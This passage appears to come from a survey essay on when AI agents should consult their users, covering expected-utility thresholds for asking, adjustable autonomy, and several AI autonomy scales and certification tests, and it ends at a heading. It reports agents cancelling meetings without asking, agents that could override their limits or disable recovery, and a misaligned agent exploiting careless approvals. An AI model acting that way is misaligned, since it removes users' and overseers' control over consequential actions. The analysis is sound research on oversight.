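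Let $p$ be the probability that the user has a particular goal $G$. Acting, $A$, has one value if the user has the goal and another if not, and so do asking, $D$ (for dialogue), and doing nothing, $\neg A$. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two values, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(D) = p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

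Like Russell and Norvig's rational agent, the program picks the option with the highest expected value. Plotted against $p$, each option's expected value is a straight line. Asking a user who wants the service is usually worth a little less than providing it, and asking a user who doesn't want it is usually much better than acting by mistake. The line for asking can therefore lie above the other two in the middle of the graph. It crosses the line for doing nothing at one threshold and the line for acting at another, and the program should ask whenever $p$ falls between them.

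For the shared storage, $p$ is now the probability that the manager wants the folder deleted. Suppose that deleting it is worth 100 if the manager wants that and −400 if not. Asking is worth 80 or −10, because even a useful question takes time, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0 either way. Then

$$\text{delete} = 100p - 400(1-p) = 500p - 400$$

$$\text{ask} = 80p - 10(1-p) = 90p - 10$$

Asking is better than leaving the folder when $90p - 10 > 0$, which means $p$ is above $1/9$, or about 0.11. Deleting is better than asking when $500p - 400 > 90p - 10$, which means $p$ is above $390/410$, or about 0.95. The agent should ask when $p$ is between those values.

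A backup makes a mistaken deletion easier to undo. Suppose it reduces the loss from 400 to 40. The value of deleting becomes $140p - 40$, which exceeds the value of asking when $p$ is above 0.60. The lower threshold stays at 0.11, because the backup doesn't affect the choice between asking and leaving the folder alone.

| Probability that the manager wants it deleted | Delete, no backup | Delete, with backup | Ask | Leave |
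|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −375 | −33 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −150 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 86 | 71 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 90 | 97.2 | 78.2 | 0 |

If the agent could not ask and there were no backup, it would delete the folder whenever $p$ was above 0.80. Being able to ask prevents some bad deletions when $p$ is between 0.80 and 0.95, and lets the agent clear folders it would otherwise have left when $p$ is between 0.11 and 0.80. Asking can therefore increase how much work an agent finishes as well as reduce its mistakes.

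The thresholds also depend on how busy the user is. If the manager is in the middle of something important and a question is worth only 60 or −40, asking is best between 0.40 and 0.90. Horvitz found that users wanted more time with longer messages before being offered help, so LookOut could wait longer when a message was longer.

This assumes that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, so that the manager wants 90% of the folders rated 0.9 deleted. Suppose an overconfident agent assigns 0.97 to a set of folders when the manager wants only 85% deleted. It doesn't ask, because at 0.97 deleting looks better than asking. Without a backup, it deletes them all and gains an average of 25 per folder, whereas asking would have gained 66.5. LookOut's probabilities came from a classifier that Horvitz's team first trained on about 500 emails relevant to the calendar and 500 irrelevant ones. Few inboxes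 have that mixture, so its estimates may have needed correction for a particular user, and the program kept learning from each user's actions.

The agent must also know how bad each mistake would be. If it wrongly assumes that a backup exists, it will delete a folder at a probability of 0.70 for an expected loss of 50, when asking would have brought an expected gain of 53. LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. This is practical for one program with one kind of task, but harder for a general agent, since nobody can list in advance how bad every possible mistake would be.

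Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly, as a compromise between acting and asking. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. The storage agent could move the folder to an archive. Such an action would have its own line on the graph, which might be higher than the other three.

Unlike a numbered scale, this rule doesn't treat contact with the user as good or bad in itself. But Horvitz reports no experiment comparing users' results with and without the rule, so the case for it rests mainly on decision theory.

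### When nobody answers

LookOut's questions were about optional help, so if the user ignored one, the program waited for a while, apologised and disappeared. Other decisions have deadlines. Under adjustable autonomy, control over a decision can move between an agent and a person while the system is running. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied this in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, using a research group whose members each had a software agent that rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations.

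In an early version, the agents learned from examples whether to decide or to ask, and acted alone if no answer came within a set time. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after its time limit expired. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and one cancelled its user's meeting with the division director without asking. Scerri and colleagues blamed the practice of handing over a decision once and then committing to the result, because it took too little account of how waiting or a mistake would harm the rest of the team.

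Their alternative was to plan a sequence. An agent might ask its user, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, and take the decision back only if there was still no answer. In simplified form, let $f(t)$ be the probability density of the user answering at time $t$ and $F(T)$ the probability of an answer by time $T$. The user's decision is worth $Q_h$, the agent's own is worth $Q_a$, and waiting until $t$ costs $W(t)$. An agent that asks and then takes the decision back at time $T$ has an expected utility of

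$$EU(T) = \int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_h - W(t)]\,dt + [1-F(T)]\,[Q_a - W(T)]$$

If waiting does no harm and the user decides better than the agent, a later $T$ is never worse. For example, the agent can leave an old folder untouched and work on others while it waits for an answer. When colleagues are waiting in a meeting room, the harm from waiting, $W(t)$, rises quickly, and the agent should take the decision back sooner. Postponing the meeting lets those colleagues leave and reduces the harm from waiting for an answer.

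Scerri and colleagues implemented this with a planning method that compares sequences of actions, and reported that the agents didn't repeat the serious errors. The agents now asked and tried a delay before cancelling anything, and could determine that one long delay was better than many short ones. The evidence comes from a single group using its own software, and people still had to specify the planner's costs. The work does show that an agent can ask a sensible question and still do damage by how it acts when no one replies.

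### The dispute over numbered levels

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued over whether levels of automation help designers. David Kaber, who had helped develop such levels, called for more detailed versions. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that researchers should at least consider abandoning the idea.

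Jamieson and Skraaning's main objection was that levels of automation don't predict how people perform in complex work. A 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found consistent effects of more automation, but only four of the experiments used participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators, and listed the correlations between the degree of automation and measures such as performance and workload. Twelve of the 15 correlations were zero. This is weak evidence that levels have no effect, because there were so few studies and the ranking method treats results that aren't statistically significant as ties. But it gives designers of complex systems little reason to rely on predictions based on levels.

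They also cited practical experience. Several airlines had begun with strict definitions of automation levels for their pilots, then dropped them because pilots can combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

In the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (O'Reilly online edition), Sheridan answers such criticism by saying that the 1978 paper that set out the scale was never intended to guide system design. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan making the same point in 2018 and giving the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that don't suit their context. Kaber defended levels as handy and argued that researchers shouldn't discard them without a replacement.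 In a 2019 review of the debate, Kaber still recommends using levels as a first step in designing a system, to identify which tasks a person and a machine could each do. Designers would then use other methods to work out how the two interact.

Both replies narrow what the scales are for, and that narrower purpose largely excludes designing consultation. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether one operator or the whole crew should talk with the automated agents, and found no useful guidance in research on levels. Neelam Naikar made a more basic objection in the same debate. As Kaber summarises it, levels describe who does what, not who can do what. One agent may ask about a folder because it has worked out that only the manager can decide, while another asks because it can't take any decision alone. The manager decides in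 both cases, so a scale of who does what puts the two agents at the same level.

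## Autonomy scales that grade what the AI system does

Naikar objects that levels of automation describe who does what but not who can do what. The same objection applies to most autonomy scales for current AI systems, which rank a system by the role it plays, the share of tasks it performs alone or how much of a program it controls. Some designers of these scales rate ability separately, so asking for help can raise a system's rating on one scale and lower it on another.

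### From tool to agent

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It rates a system's performance against that of adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" one matches the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard.

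Morris and colleagues call the ability to know "when to ask for clarification or assistance from a human" a key prerequisite for generality, along with the ability to learn new tasks. Both are metacognitive abilities, which concern a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. To know when to ask, a system has to be aware of its limits and predict accurately how well it will do on a task.

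It is less clear how much this prerequisite would count in practice. Morris and colleagues want a future AGI benchmark to test whether systems know when to ask, but they didn't build one. They expect the overall pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, and they leave open whether a system would have to pass the metacognitive tasks in particular. A system that was excellent at everything except asking might therefore still pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 framework of cognitive abilities, lists knowledge of one's own limitations under metacognition. An agent needs that knowledge to ask at the right moment, but it could have it and still guess instead of asking.

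Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by the relation between the person and the AI.

| Level | Role of the AI | How the work is divided | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1 | Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts of it | Using a search engine |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents |
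| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts autonomously |

In Morris and colleagues' table, the person starts the contact at level 2, either side can at level 3, and the AI leads at level 4. The entry for level 5 mentions no person, much like the shortened version of Sheridan and Verplank's top level. But the paper's text describes a level 5 agent as able to act without continuous human oversight "but knows when to consult humans", so someone who saw only the table would miss this and conclude that asking is a sign of missing autonomy. Morris and colleagues also write that levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system is good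 at skills such as learning when to ask for help.

They also expected level 5 to become workable only with an Exceptional AGI or stronger. Generality requires knowing when to ask, so their most autonomous agent needs this ability.

The scale doesn't specify how much consultation level 5 allows. An agent that asks the office manager about one folder in 10,000 seems to qualify. If it needs the manager's opinion on every batch of fifty, it looks more like level 4, where the person gives guidance and feedback. It could still be level 4 even if every batch raised a question that only the manager could answer.

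A low level also doesn't imply a weak system. More capable models make higher levels possible, but designers and users choose the level, and Morris and colleagues say they needn't choose the highest available. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by their users' roles, likewise treats autonomy as a design decision that can be separate from capability. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) criticises Morris and colleagues' levels for describing human deployment choices instead of the system's own capacity for self-direction. This criticism resembles Naikar's, and it is fair if the aim is to measure the system.

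### Six levels adapted from cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control. Their six levels, adapted from those for driving automation, divide the work between the system and its principal, or user.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
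| A.1: restricted | Performs a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2: partial | Performs a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged and ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Provides input for critical determinations |
| A.4: high | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Maintains oversight when those circumstances don't hold |
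| A.5: full | Performs all tasks | Exercises no oversight or control |

Only the definition of A.3 mentions the principal's input, and it doesn't specify whether the agent requests that input or the principal volunteers it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at A.3 because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. They put the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equipped with tools, at the same level because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. They rate Waymo's driverless car A.4 but note that it may request human assistance in unusual cases, so a system can evidently ask for help and still rate above A.3.

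SAE International's standard requires a level 3 car to request help in time and a level 4 car to be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel omit both requirements from their summary of the standard and from their own levels, which they borrowed from it. Outside its usual circumstances, an A.4 agent can fall back on the principal's oversight, whereas a level 4 car can't depend on anyone to respond. In that respect A.4 is closer to SAE level 3, but an A.4 agent isn't required to request help in time.

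Suppose an A.4 agent can clear any folder that has a known owner. When it reaches the ownerless folder in the company's shared storage, the manager's oversight is supposed to apply. But unless the agent reports the problem, the manager has to be watching closely enough to notice it.

### Does more autonomy require less direction?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that higher autonomy can come only from "a reduction in the frequency and strength" of external direction or oversight. If they are right, an agent can't become more autonomous while consulting its user just as often and taking just as much direction from the answers.

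The claim is about how people treat an agent, so it doesn't follow from their definition of autonomy, which is about what the agent has the capacity to do. An agent that could make a reasonable guess about the ownerless folder still has that capacity when it asks the manager instead.

Frequency and strength can also move in opposite directions. One agent might request approval for each of sixty-one folders, and the manager might approve them all without reading the requests. Another might ask only whether the company still needs records from staff who have left, then apply the answer to every such folder. That one answer directs the second agent's work more than any of the approvals directed the first's. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no method for weighing frequency against strength.

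The amount of work matters too. An agent that clears 61 folders and asks two questions averages about one question per 30 folders. If a better agent clears 6,100 folders and asks 20 questions, it averages one per 305. The manager receives ten times as many questions from the better agent, although that agent needs a tenth as much help per folder.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own advice on governance also makes the claim hard to take literally. They suggest that an A.1 system may need only periodic review, while an A.4 system may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it, so oversight would become more frequent as autonomy rises. This advice is consistent with the claim if the claim is only about direction that an agent needs in order to act, because people can constantly watch a highly autonomous agent without telling it what to do.

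On this narrower reading, a question that only the manager can answer needn't count against an agent's autonomy, because a more capable agent would have to ask it too.

### Impact, generality and underspecified goals

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate agents on three other dimensions. Efficacy, rated from E.0 to E.5, combines how much an agent can change its environment with the kind of environment it works in. An agent that affects the world only through human intermediaries usually scores one level lower than one that has the same degree of impact but acts directly. Here too, involving a person can lower the rating, but a lower rating also means less potential for harm.

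Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality from G.0, for a system that can't perform a task in any domain, to G.5, for one that can perform all human cognitive tasks. They build on Morris and colleagues' account of generality, but they don't mention knowing when to ask for help at any level.

The levels of goal complexity start at GC.0, where a system has no goal and so isn't an agent. At GC.1 and GC.2 the agent pursues a single goal, by a direct route or a longer one. A GC.3 agent breaks a complex goal into subgoals, and a GC.4 agent has to balance and sequence many of them. At GC.5, the agent can also generate its own goals without limit and "interpret underspecified objectives".

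A request to clear out old files is underspecified because it doesn't define "old". The definition pairs interpretation with generating goals, which suggests that the agent itself supplies whatever is missing, although asking the manager could also be part of interpreting the request. The definition also doesn't require the agent's interpretation to match what the user meant. An agent that decided "old" meant three years would seem to meet the description better than one that asked, even if the manager had meant ten.

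Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't recommend aiming for the top of every scale. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's capabilities are aligned and limited and its effects are contained. They also warn that people may struggle to judge whether an agent with complex goals is pursuing the right ones. An agent that asks about unclear goals would ease that problem, but asking doesn't raise its goal complexity level.

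### Control over the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides agents into five levels by how much of a program the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
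| Tool call | Which tool to run and with what inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Even an agent quite low on this scale can consult a person. A router might choose between answering a customer and passing the question to an employee, and a tool-calling model might have a tool for messaging its user. From the multi-step level up, the model also controls whether the program continues, so it can decide to pause a long job. Frequent consultation doesn't lower an agent's level, so a multi-step agent that asked the manager about all sixty-one folders would still be a multi-step agent.

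Mitchell and colleagues also write that higher levels correspond to less user input, but their table doesn't measure that input. Their top level is ambiguous. By the table's description, a coding agent that writes a script and runs it after its user approves seems to be fully autonomous. In the paper's introduction, however, they reserve the term for systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that can't bypass the approval step.

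They argue against full autonomy on the premise that people have less control over a more autonomous system. They collected claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, identified 14 values at stake and judged how greater autonomy affects each one. They found that it increases the risk for nine values, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy, and brings both risks and benefits for the other five, including efficiency and helpfulness to users.

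Mitchell and colleagues explain the rising risk partly by how errors spread. A mistake by a simple system may lead it to choose the wrong tool, but in a multi-step agent one error can cause others. At the first four levels, developers control which code an agent can access, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code could create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance between the two.

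These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since the paper doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Its case against the top level, where an agent might override its limits, is stronger than its case that risk rises steadily with each level.

Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable override systems and clear boundaries, which work even if an agent never asks anything. In their historical example, from 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems, so the faulty computers didn't have to recognise their own mistake. An agent that asks good questions gives its user control only over the decisions it recognises as doubtful, so the user still needs another safeguard against problems the agent doesn't recognise.

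### Objections to the case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues respond to several arguments for full autonomy. Some supporters think that fully autonomous agents could help people understand human intelligence, or that powerful AI could counterbalance human errors. Others expect AGI to help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and one author they cite argues that AGI would be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AGI. Their reply answers the argument about AGI's benefits only if a partly autonomous AGI could deliver most of those benefits, which the paper doesn't show.

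*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) also opposes full autonomy but defines it differently. At the highest of its three levels, an AI system can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent that writes unrestricted code to pursue its user's goal could be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition without reaching that level.

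Autonomy may sometimes reduce risk. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that driverless vehicles must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, without time to consult a human, so waiting for a person could be more dangerous than acting. The same paper accepts that autonomy reduces human control and creates risks of its own. The example has little bearing on most office work, where dealing with an old folder can wait until the manager replies.

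Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whom Morris and colleagues cite, raises the more serious challenge. He argued in 2020 that high levels of automation can coexist with high levels of human control. A manager who can see every deletion and restore any folder keeps a good deal of control, however many folders the agent deletes alone. If Shneiderman is right, Mitchell and colleagues' premise fails as a general rule, and the risk from an agent depends heavily on the design of the system around it. His argument is a weaker defense of agents at their top level, because an agent that can override its constraints might also disable the means of restoring folders.

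### The OECD's scale of action autonomy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, includes a shorter scale in its framework for classifying AI systems. The OECD (2021) lists four levels of action autonomy: none (human support), low (human in the loop), medium (human on the loop) and high (human out of the loop).

In common usage, a human in the loop has to approve an action before the system takes it, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human out of the loop neither approves nor watches. In the shared-storage example, the manager is in the loop at the approval gate, on the loop when following the log, and out of the loop when the agent deletes the folder and moves on with nobody watching.

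As on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, no single level fits an agent that decides for itself when to pause. The manager is out of the loop for the first sixty folders, then in the loop when the agent pauses at the next one.

The OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares the features that existing definitions attribute to AI agents and agentic AI. In a summary of the paper, the OECD describes both as involving systems with a degree of autonomy.

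### Placing an agent that asks often and well

One recent scale makes good judgement about handing over control a condition for a higher level. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Mirsky with six levels, from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone. An L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and transfer control to a human on its own initiative, rather than just getting stuck and waiting.

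Suppose the storage agent clears 10,000 folders and asks the manager 40 questions while doing so. Only the manager can answer them, and the agent follows every answer correctly. The table shows how each scale would treat this case.

| Scale | Who starts the contact? | Is asking the agent's own ability? | What does asking well do to the rating? | Where the agent fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, generality | The system | Yes | Helps the system to qualify as general | Gets credit for its questions |
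| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | The person at level 2, the AI at level 4 | Yes, in the text on levels 3 to 5 | Helps to make the higher levels workable | Level 4 or 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Not stated | Not listed | May lower it if the answers are critical | A.3, or A.4 if its questions count as unusual cases |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Not stated | Not listed, though the model can choose to ask | Nothing | Multi-step agent |
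| OECD | Not stated | Not distinguished | Nothing, or lowers it while the agent waits | High for most folders, low for 40 |
| Mirsky, as described in *Agents of Chaos* | The agent | Yes, from L3 | Can raise it from L2 to L3 | At least L3, if it also recognises the limits of its competence |

All of these scales can classify the agent, but most don't measure the quality of its questions. If the agent instead asked about 40 folders chosen at random, while deleting records that the company needed, its level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale and its OECD rating would stay the same. Its level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale might even rise, because the agent would no longer be relying on the manager for the decisions that mattered. Only Morris and colleagues' account of when to ask and Mirsky's L3 give a clear reason to rate the agent lower.

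*Agents of Chaos* applied Mirsky's distinction to the agents it studied. It placed them at L2 because they sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners.

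## A scale built on the user's role, and how its levels are tested

Most of the scales in the previous section describe the AI system's part in the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, describes the user's part instead. Its five levels run from a user who directs the agent to one who can only watch it. Consulting the user well is a key skill for an agent at level 3 and matters less at level 4, and at level 5 the agent doesn't consult the user at all. The paper also proposes a test to find an agent's level, but it mostly measures how much help the agent needs rather than the user's role.

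### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Involvement can mean anything from direct control to light supervision. Because the definition refers to design, autonomy is something developers choose, though capability can influence it. Developers can use the same model, tools and environment to build an agent that checks every step with its user or one that never does. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak agent can have high autonomy if it handles simple, well-defined tasks alone.

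They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that often asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. In the shared-storage example, letting the agent delete folders as well as list them would increase its agency. Having it ask the manager about the ownerless folder would reduce its autonomy without changing its agency.

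The user can be another AI system. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user, and the specialist may ask the chatbot to clarify the question. A low autonomy level therefore doesn't guarantee that any human is involved.

### One research request at five levels

Feng and colleagues apply all five levels to the same agent and the same request to show that the levels don't depend on capability. The agent can operate a computer's graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

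| Level and user's role | Who starts the contact | What the agent must detect | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | Usually the user, though the agent may offer suggestions | Choices that depend on the user's preferences | Plans the work, and requests or approves each action |
| 2: collaborator | Either side | Progress and obstacles that the user should know about | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
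| 3: consultant | Mostly the agent | What the user could contribute, and when | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4: approver | Mostly the agent | Blockers and consequential actions | Approves or refuses, and can set conditions for approval in advance |
| 5: observer | Nobody | Obstacles that it has to get around alone | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

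At level 1, the user does the planning. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and can summarise a report the user is reading at the click of a button. Unless the user tells it to, it doesn't decide which sources are more reliable, because that takes subjective judgement. So even the least autonomous agent on the scale has to notice when a decision depends on the user's preferences, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

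At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent meets a paywall, it notifies the user, who tells it to skip the article. If it starts searching in circles or inventing references, the user can take over. The user and agent communicate more often at this level than at any other.

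At level 3, the agent plans and does most of the work. The user reviews the plan and asks the agent to leave out the data analysis until they have seen the research questions. As the agent works, it asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user may no longer be able to edit the agent's work directly, but can comment on it, pause the agent or have it redo a step.

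Feng and colleagues treat consultation as a capability that a developer can build well or badly. They write that successful level 3 agents need "productive and timely consultation". The agent should know what expertise and preferences its user could contribute. It also has to ask at the right time, since the same user may give quite different feedback at different stages of a project. They suggest that an agent may need a training period with each user, and that developers should provide ways to collect richer feedback than a yes or no. They leave open how an agent should decide when to ask and what it should do if one requested change forces several others.

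Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale also has a "consultant" level, but there the consultant is the AI, which a person calls on for help, while on Feng's scale it is the user, whom the agent calls on. Lassiter and Bent reproduce both scales, with the AI as consultant at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale and the user as consultant at level 3 of Feng's. A product description that mentions only a "consultant" level could therefore mean either an agent that waits for its user's questions or one that asks the user questions.

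At level 4, the agent shows the user its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It asks for login details for some of its sources and skips other articles it can't open. It chooses its own datasets. If an analysis tool requires an access key, the agent asks the user for one, and changes the analysis if the user has none. Agents at lower levels also tell the user about obstacles like these, but they ask for opinions and preferences as well.

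Before writing the report, the level 4 agent asks the user to confirm that it should be an informal document with bullet points. A level 3 agent might instead have asked what the user wanted from the report. The format question fits level 4 awkwardly, since Feng and colleagues write that agents at this level contact their users only to resolve blockers, and the agent could write the report without an answer. The question seems to count as a request for approval because the agent has already chosen the format.

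A level 4 agent has fewer reasons to contact its user than a level 3 agent, but failing to do so when it should may do more harm because the user isn't following the work closely. Feng and colleagues doubt that agents can reliably recognise which actions are consequential. They also worry that users will approve requests without thinking, and that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

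The level 5 agent takes the original request and returns a finished report with code and charts. When it meets a blocker, it keeps trying solutions or works around it. The user can read the log but can't correct the agent or answer questions, and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. If this agent reached the ownerless folder, it would have to decide on its own what to do with it, and a manager who saw a mistake coming could prevent it only by stopping the whole job.

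### Why the top level has no room for a question

Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent as one that doesn't require user involvement and has "no means for" it. These are different conditions. Suppose the storage agent clears a million folders and asks the manager about only one. It hardly needs the manager, but it stays at level 4 because it can still ask. An agent that needs approval every ten minutes is also at level 4.

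The definition makes some sense for a scale of user roles, because if an agent might ask a question, someone has to be available to answer it, even if the question comes only once a year. Another developer connecting the agent to a larger system would need to know whether the agent can ask questions, and therefore whether someone has to be on call.

However, it also means that a developer can't move this agent to level 5 by making it better at its job, only by removing its means of asking. That change adds no capability and takes away a safeguard for the one folder in a million. Morris and colleagues define the top level differently, since their most autonomous agent can still judge when to consult people.

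Feng and colleagues write that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up when nobody corrects them. They think it may be justified when a user's input would make the result worse, for instance because the material is too complex for the user to follow, or when the agent works in a closed environment such as a simulation. But an agent could ignore poor advice on a complex subject and still ask what the user wants the work for. Their examples of level 5 systems as of June 2025 were Voyager and The AI Scientist, both research projects. They placed commercial coding agents such as Devin at level 4.

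An agent's level depends on the kind of question it asks as well as the number. If the storage agent asks permission to delete one ownerless folder, it behaves like a level 4 agent. If it asks whether "old" means three years or ten, it is asking for a preference, which belongs to level 3. A lower level doesn't always mean more interruptions, because a level 3 agent might ask only that one question in the whole job, while a level 4 agent could make hundreds of approval requests.

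### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose that developers obtain an "autonomy certificate", a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. It would apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. A third party, such as a government agency, a nonprofit organisation or a company, would issue it.

A developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the results supported the case, it would issue the certificate. Otherwise, it would ask for a revised agent or a better case. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. For example, a new tool that could alter a database would create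 situations in which the agent should seek approval.

Certificates could help people who combine several agents. Agents that are all at level 1 wait for instructions, while a group entirely at level 5 may communicate too little for anyone to steer or debug the system. Certificates could also help safety testers choose what to examine, such as long-term planning in level 4 and 5 agents or the decision to seek feedback in level 2 and 3 agents.

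A certificate could support a claim that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer could cite the guarantee that a level 3 agent will consult its user before acting in a high-stakes setting. This argument works only if the issuer has tested whether the agent does consult its user.

### The assisted evaluation

The proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, gives the agent a standby user, who can be a person or another AI system. The evaluator first sets a pass mark $T$ for the tasks and then proceeds as follows:

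1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it scores at least $T$ on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, the user gives the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions. If it still fails, the user adds level 3 help, and so on. The user keeps a record of what they do.
3. Once the agent reaches $T$, the evaluator uses that record to assign a level.

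To reduce the cost, the evaluator can start at the level where they expect the agent to be. They then run another round with less help if the agent passes, or more if it fails.

Suppose the pass mark is 80%. Agent A's developer built it to consult the user on key choices, but if the user doesn't reply, it makes a reasonable guess and carries on. It scores 85% alone. Agent B scores 60% alone and 85% when a user approves or rejects its actions.

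| | Score alone | Score with approvals | Level assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 85% | Not needed | 5 |
| Agent B | 60% | 85% | 4 |

Agent A gets the level for agents that can't consult anyone, although its developer designed it to consult. Starting the test at level 3 wouldn't change this. Agent A would pass, the evaluator would reduce the help until there was none, and Agent A would pass again. This happens because the test finds the least help an agent needs, whereas the levels describe the user involvement its developer designed.

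The result also depends on things that have little to do with either agent's design. With a pass mark of 60%, agent B would be at level 5 too. A better model could move agent B from level 4 to level 5 even if its developer left every rule about approval unchanged. If agent A waited for an answer instead of guessing, it would fail the first round and probably end up at level 3, even though it asked the same questions. The test is therefore hard to use for a property that developers can supposedly set independently of capability.

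The errors could affect how companies control their agents. *TrustX ARC*, the risk framework by Liu and colleagues, adopts Feng's levels and puts every level 5 agent in its high-risk tier, where the controls include validation by a third party. Levels 3 and 4 only raise a borderline case from low to medium risk. The assessor simply selects a level. If the assessor relied on an assisted evaluation, agent A could face stricter controls than agent B, even though agent A checks its choices with the user and agent B makes more mistakes when working alone.

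Agent B's rating could be the more dangerous one. The test doesn't specify whether the agent must request the approvals or the evaluator may offer them. If the evaluator offers them without being asked, agent B could receive a level 4 certificate and then never seek approval when deployed.

The assisted evaluation is a reasonable test of what an agent could do with a given amount of help, though it doesn't identify the user's role. Feng and colleagues point out that company safety policies often check whether an AI system can complete a dangerous task alone. An agent that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval may be almost as risky as one that needs no approval, and the assisted evaluation would detect such an agent.

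*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy using only the first round of this test. Its measure is the greatest task complexity at which an agent working from start to finish keeps its success rate above a set threshold. Under that definition, agent A's habit of consulting could affect its measured autonomy only by changing its success rate.

### Scoring the help an agent requests

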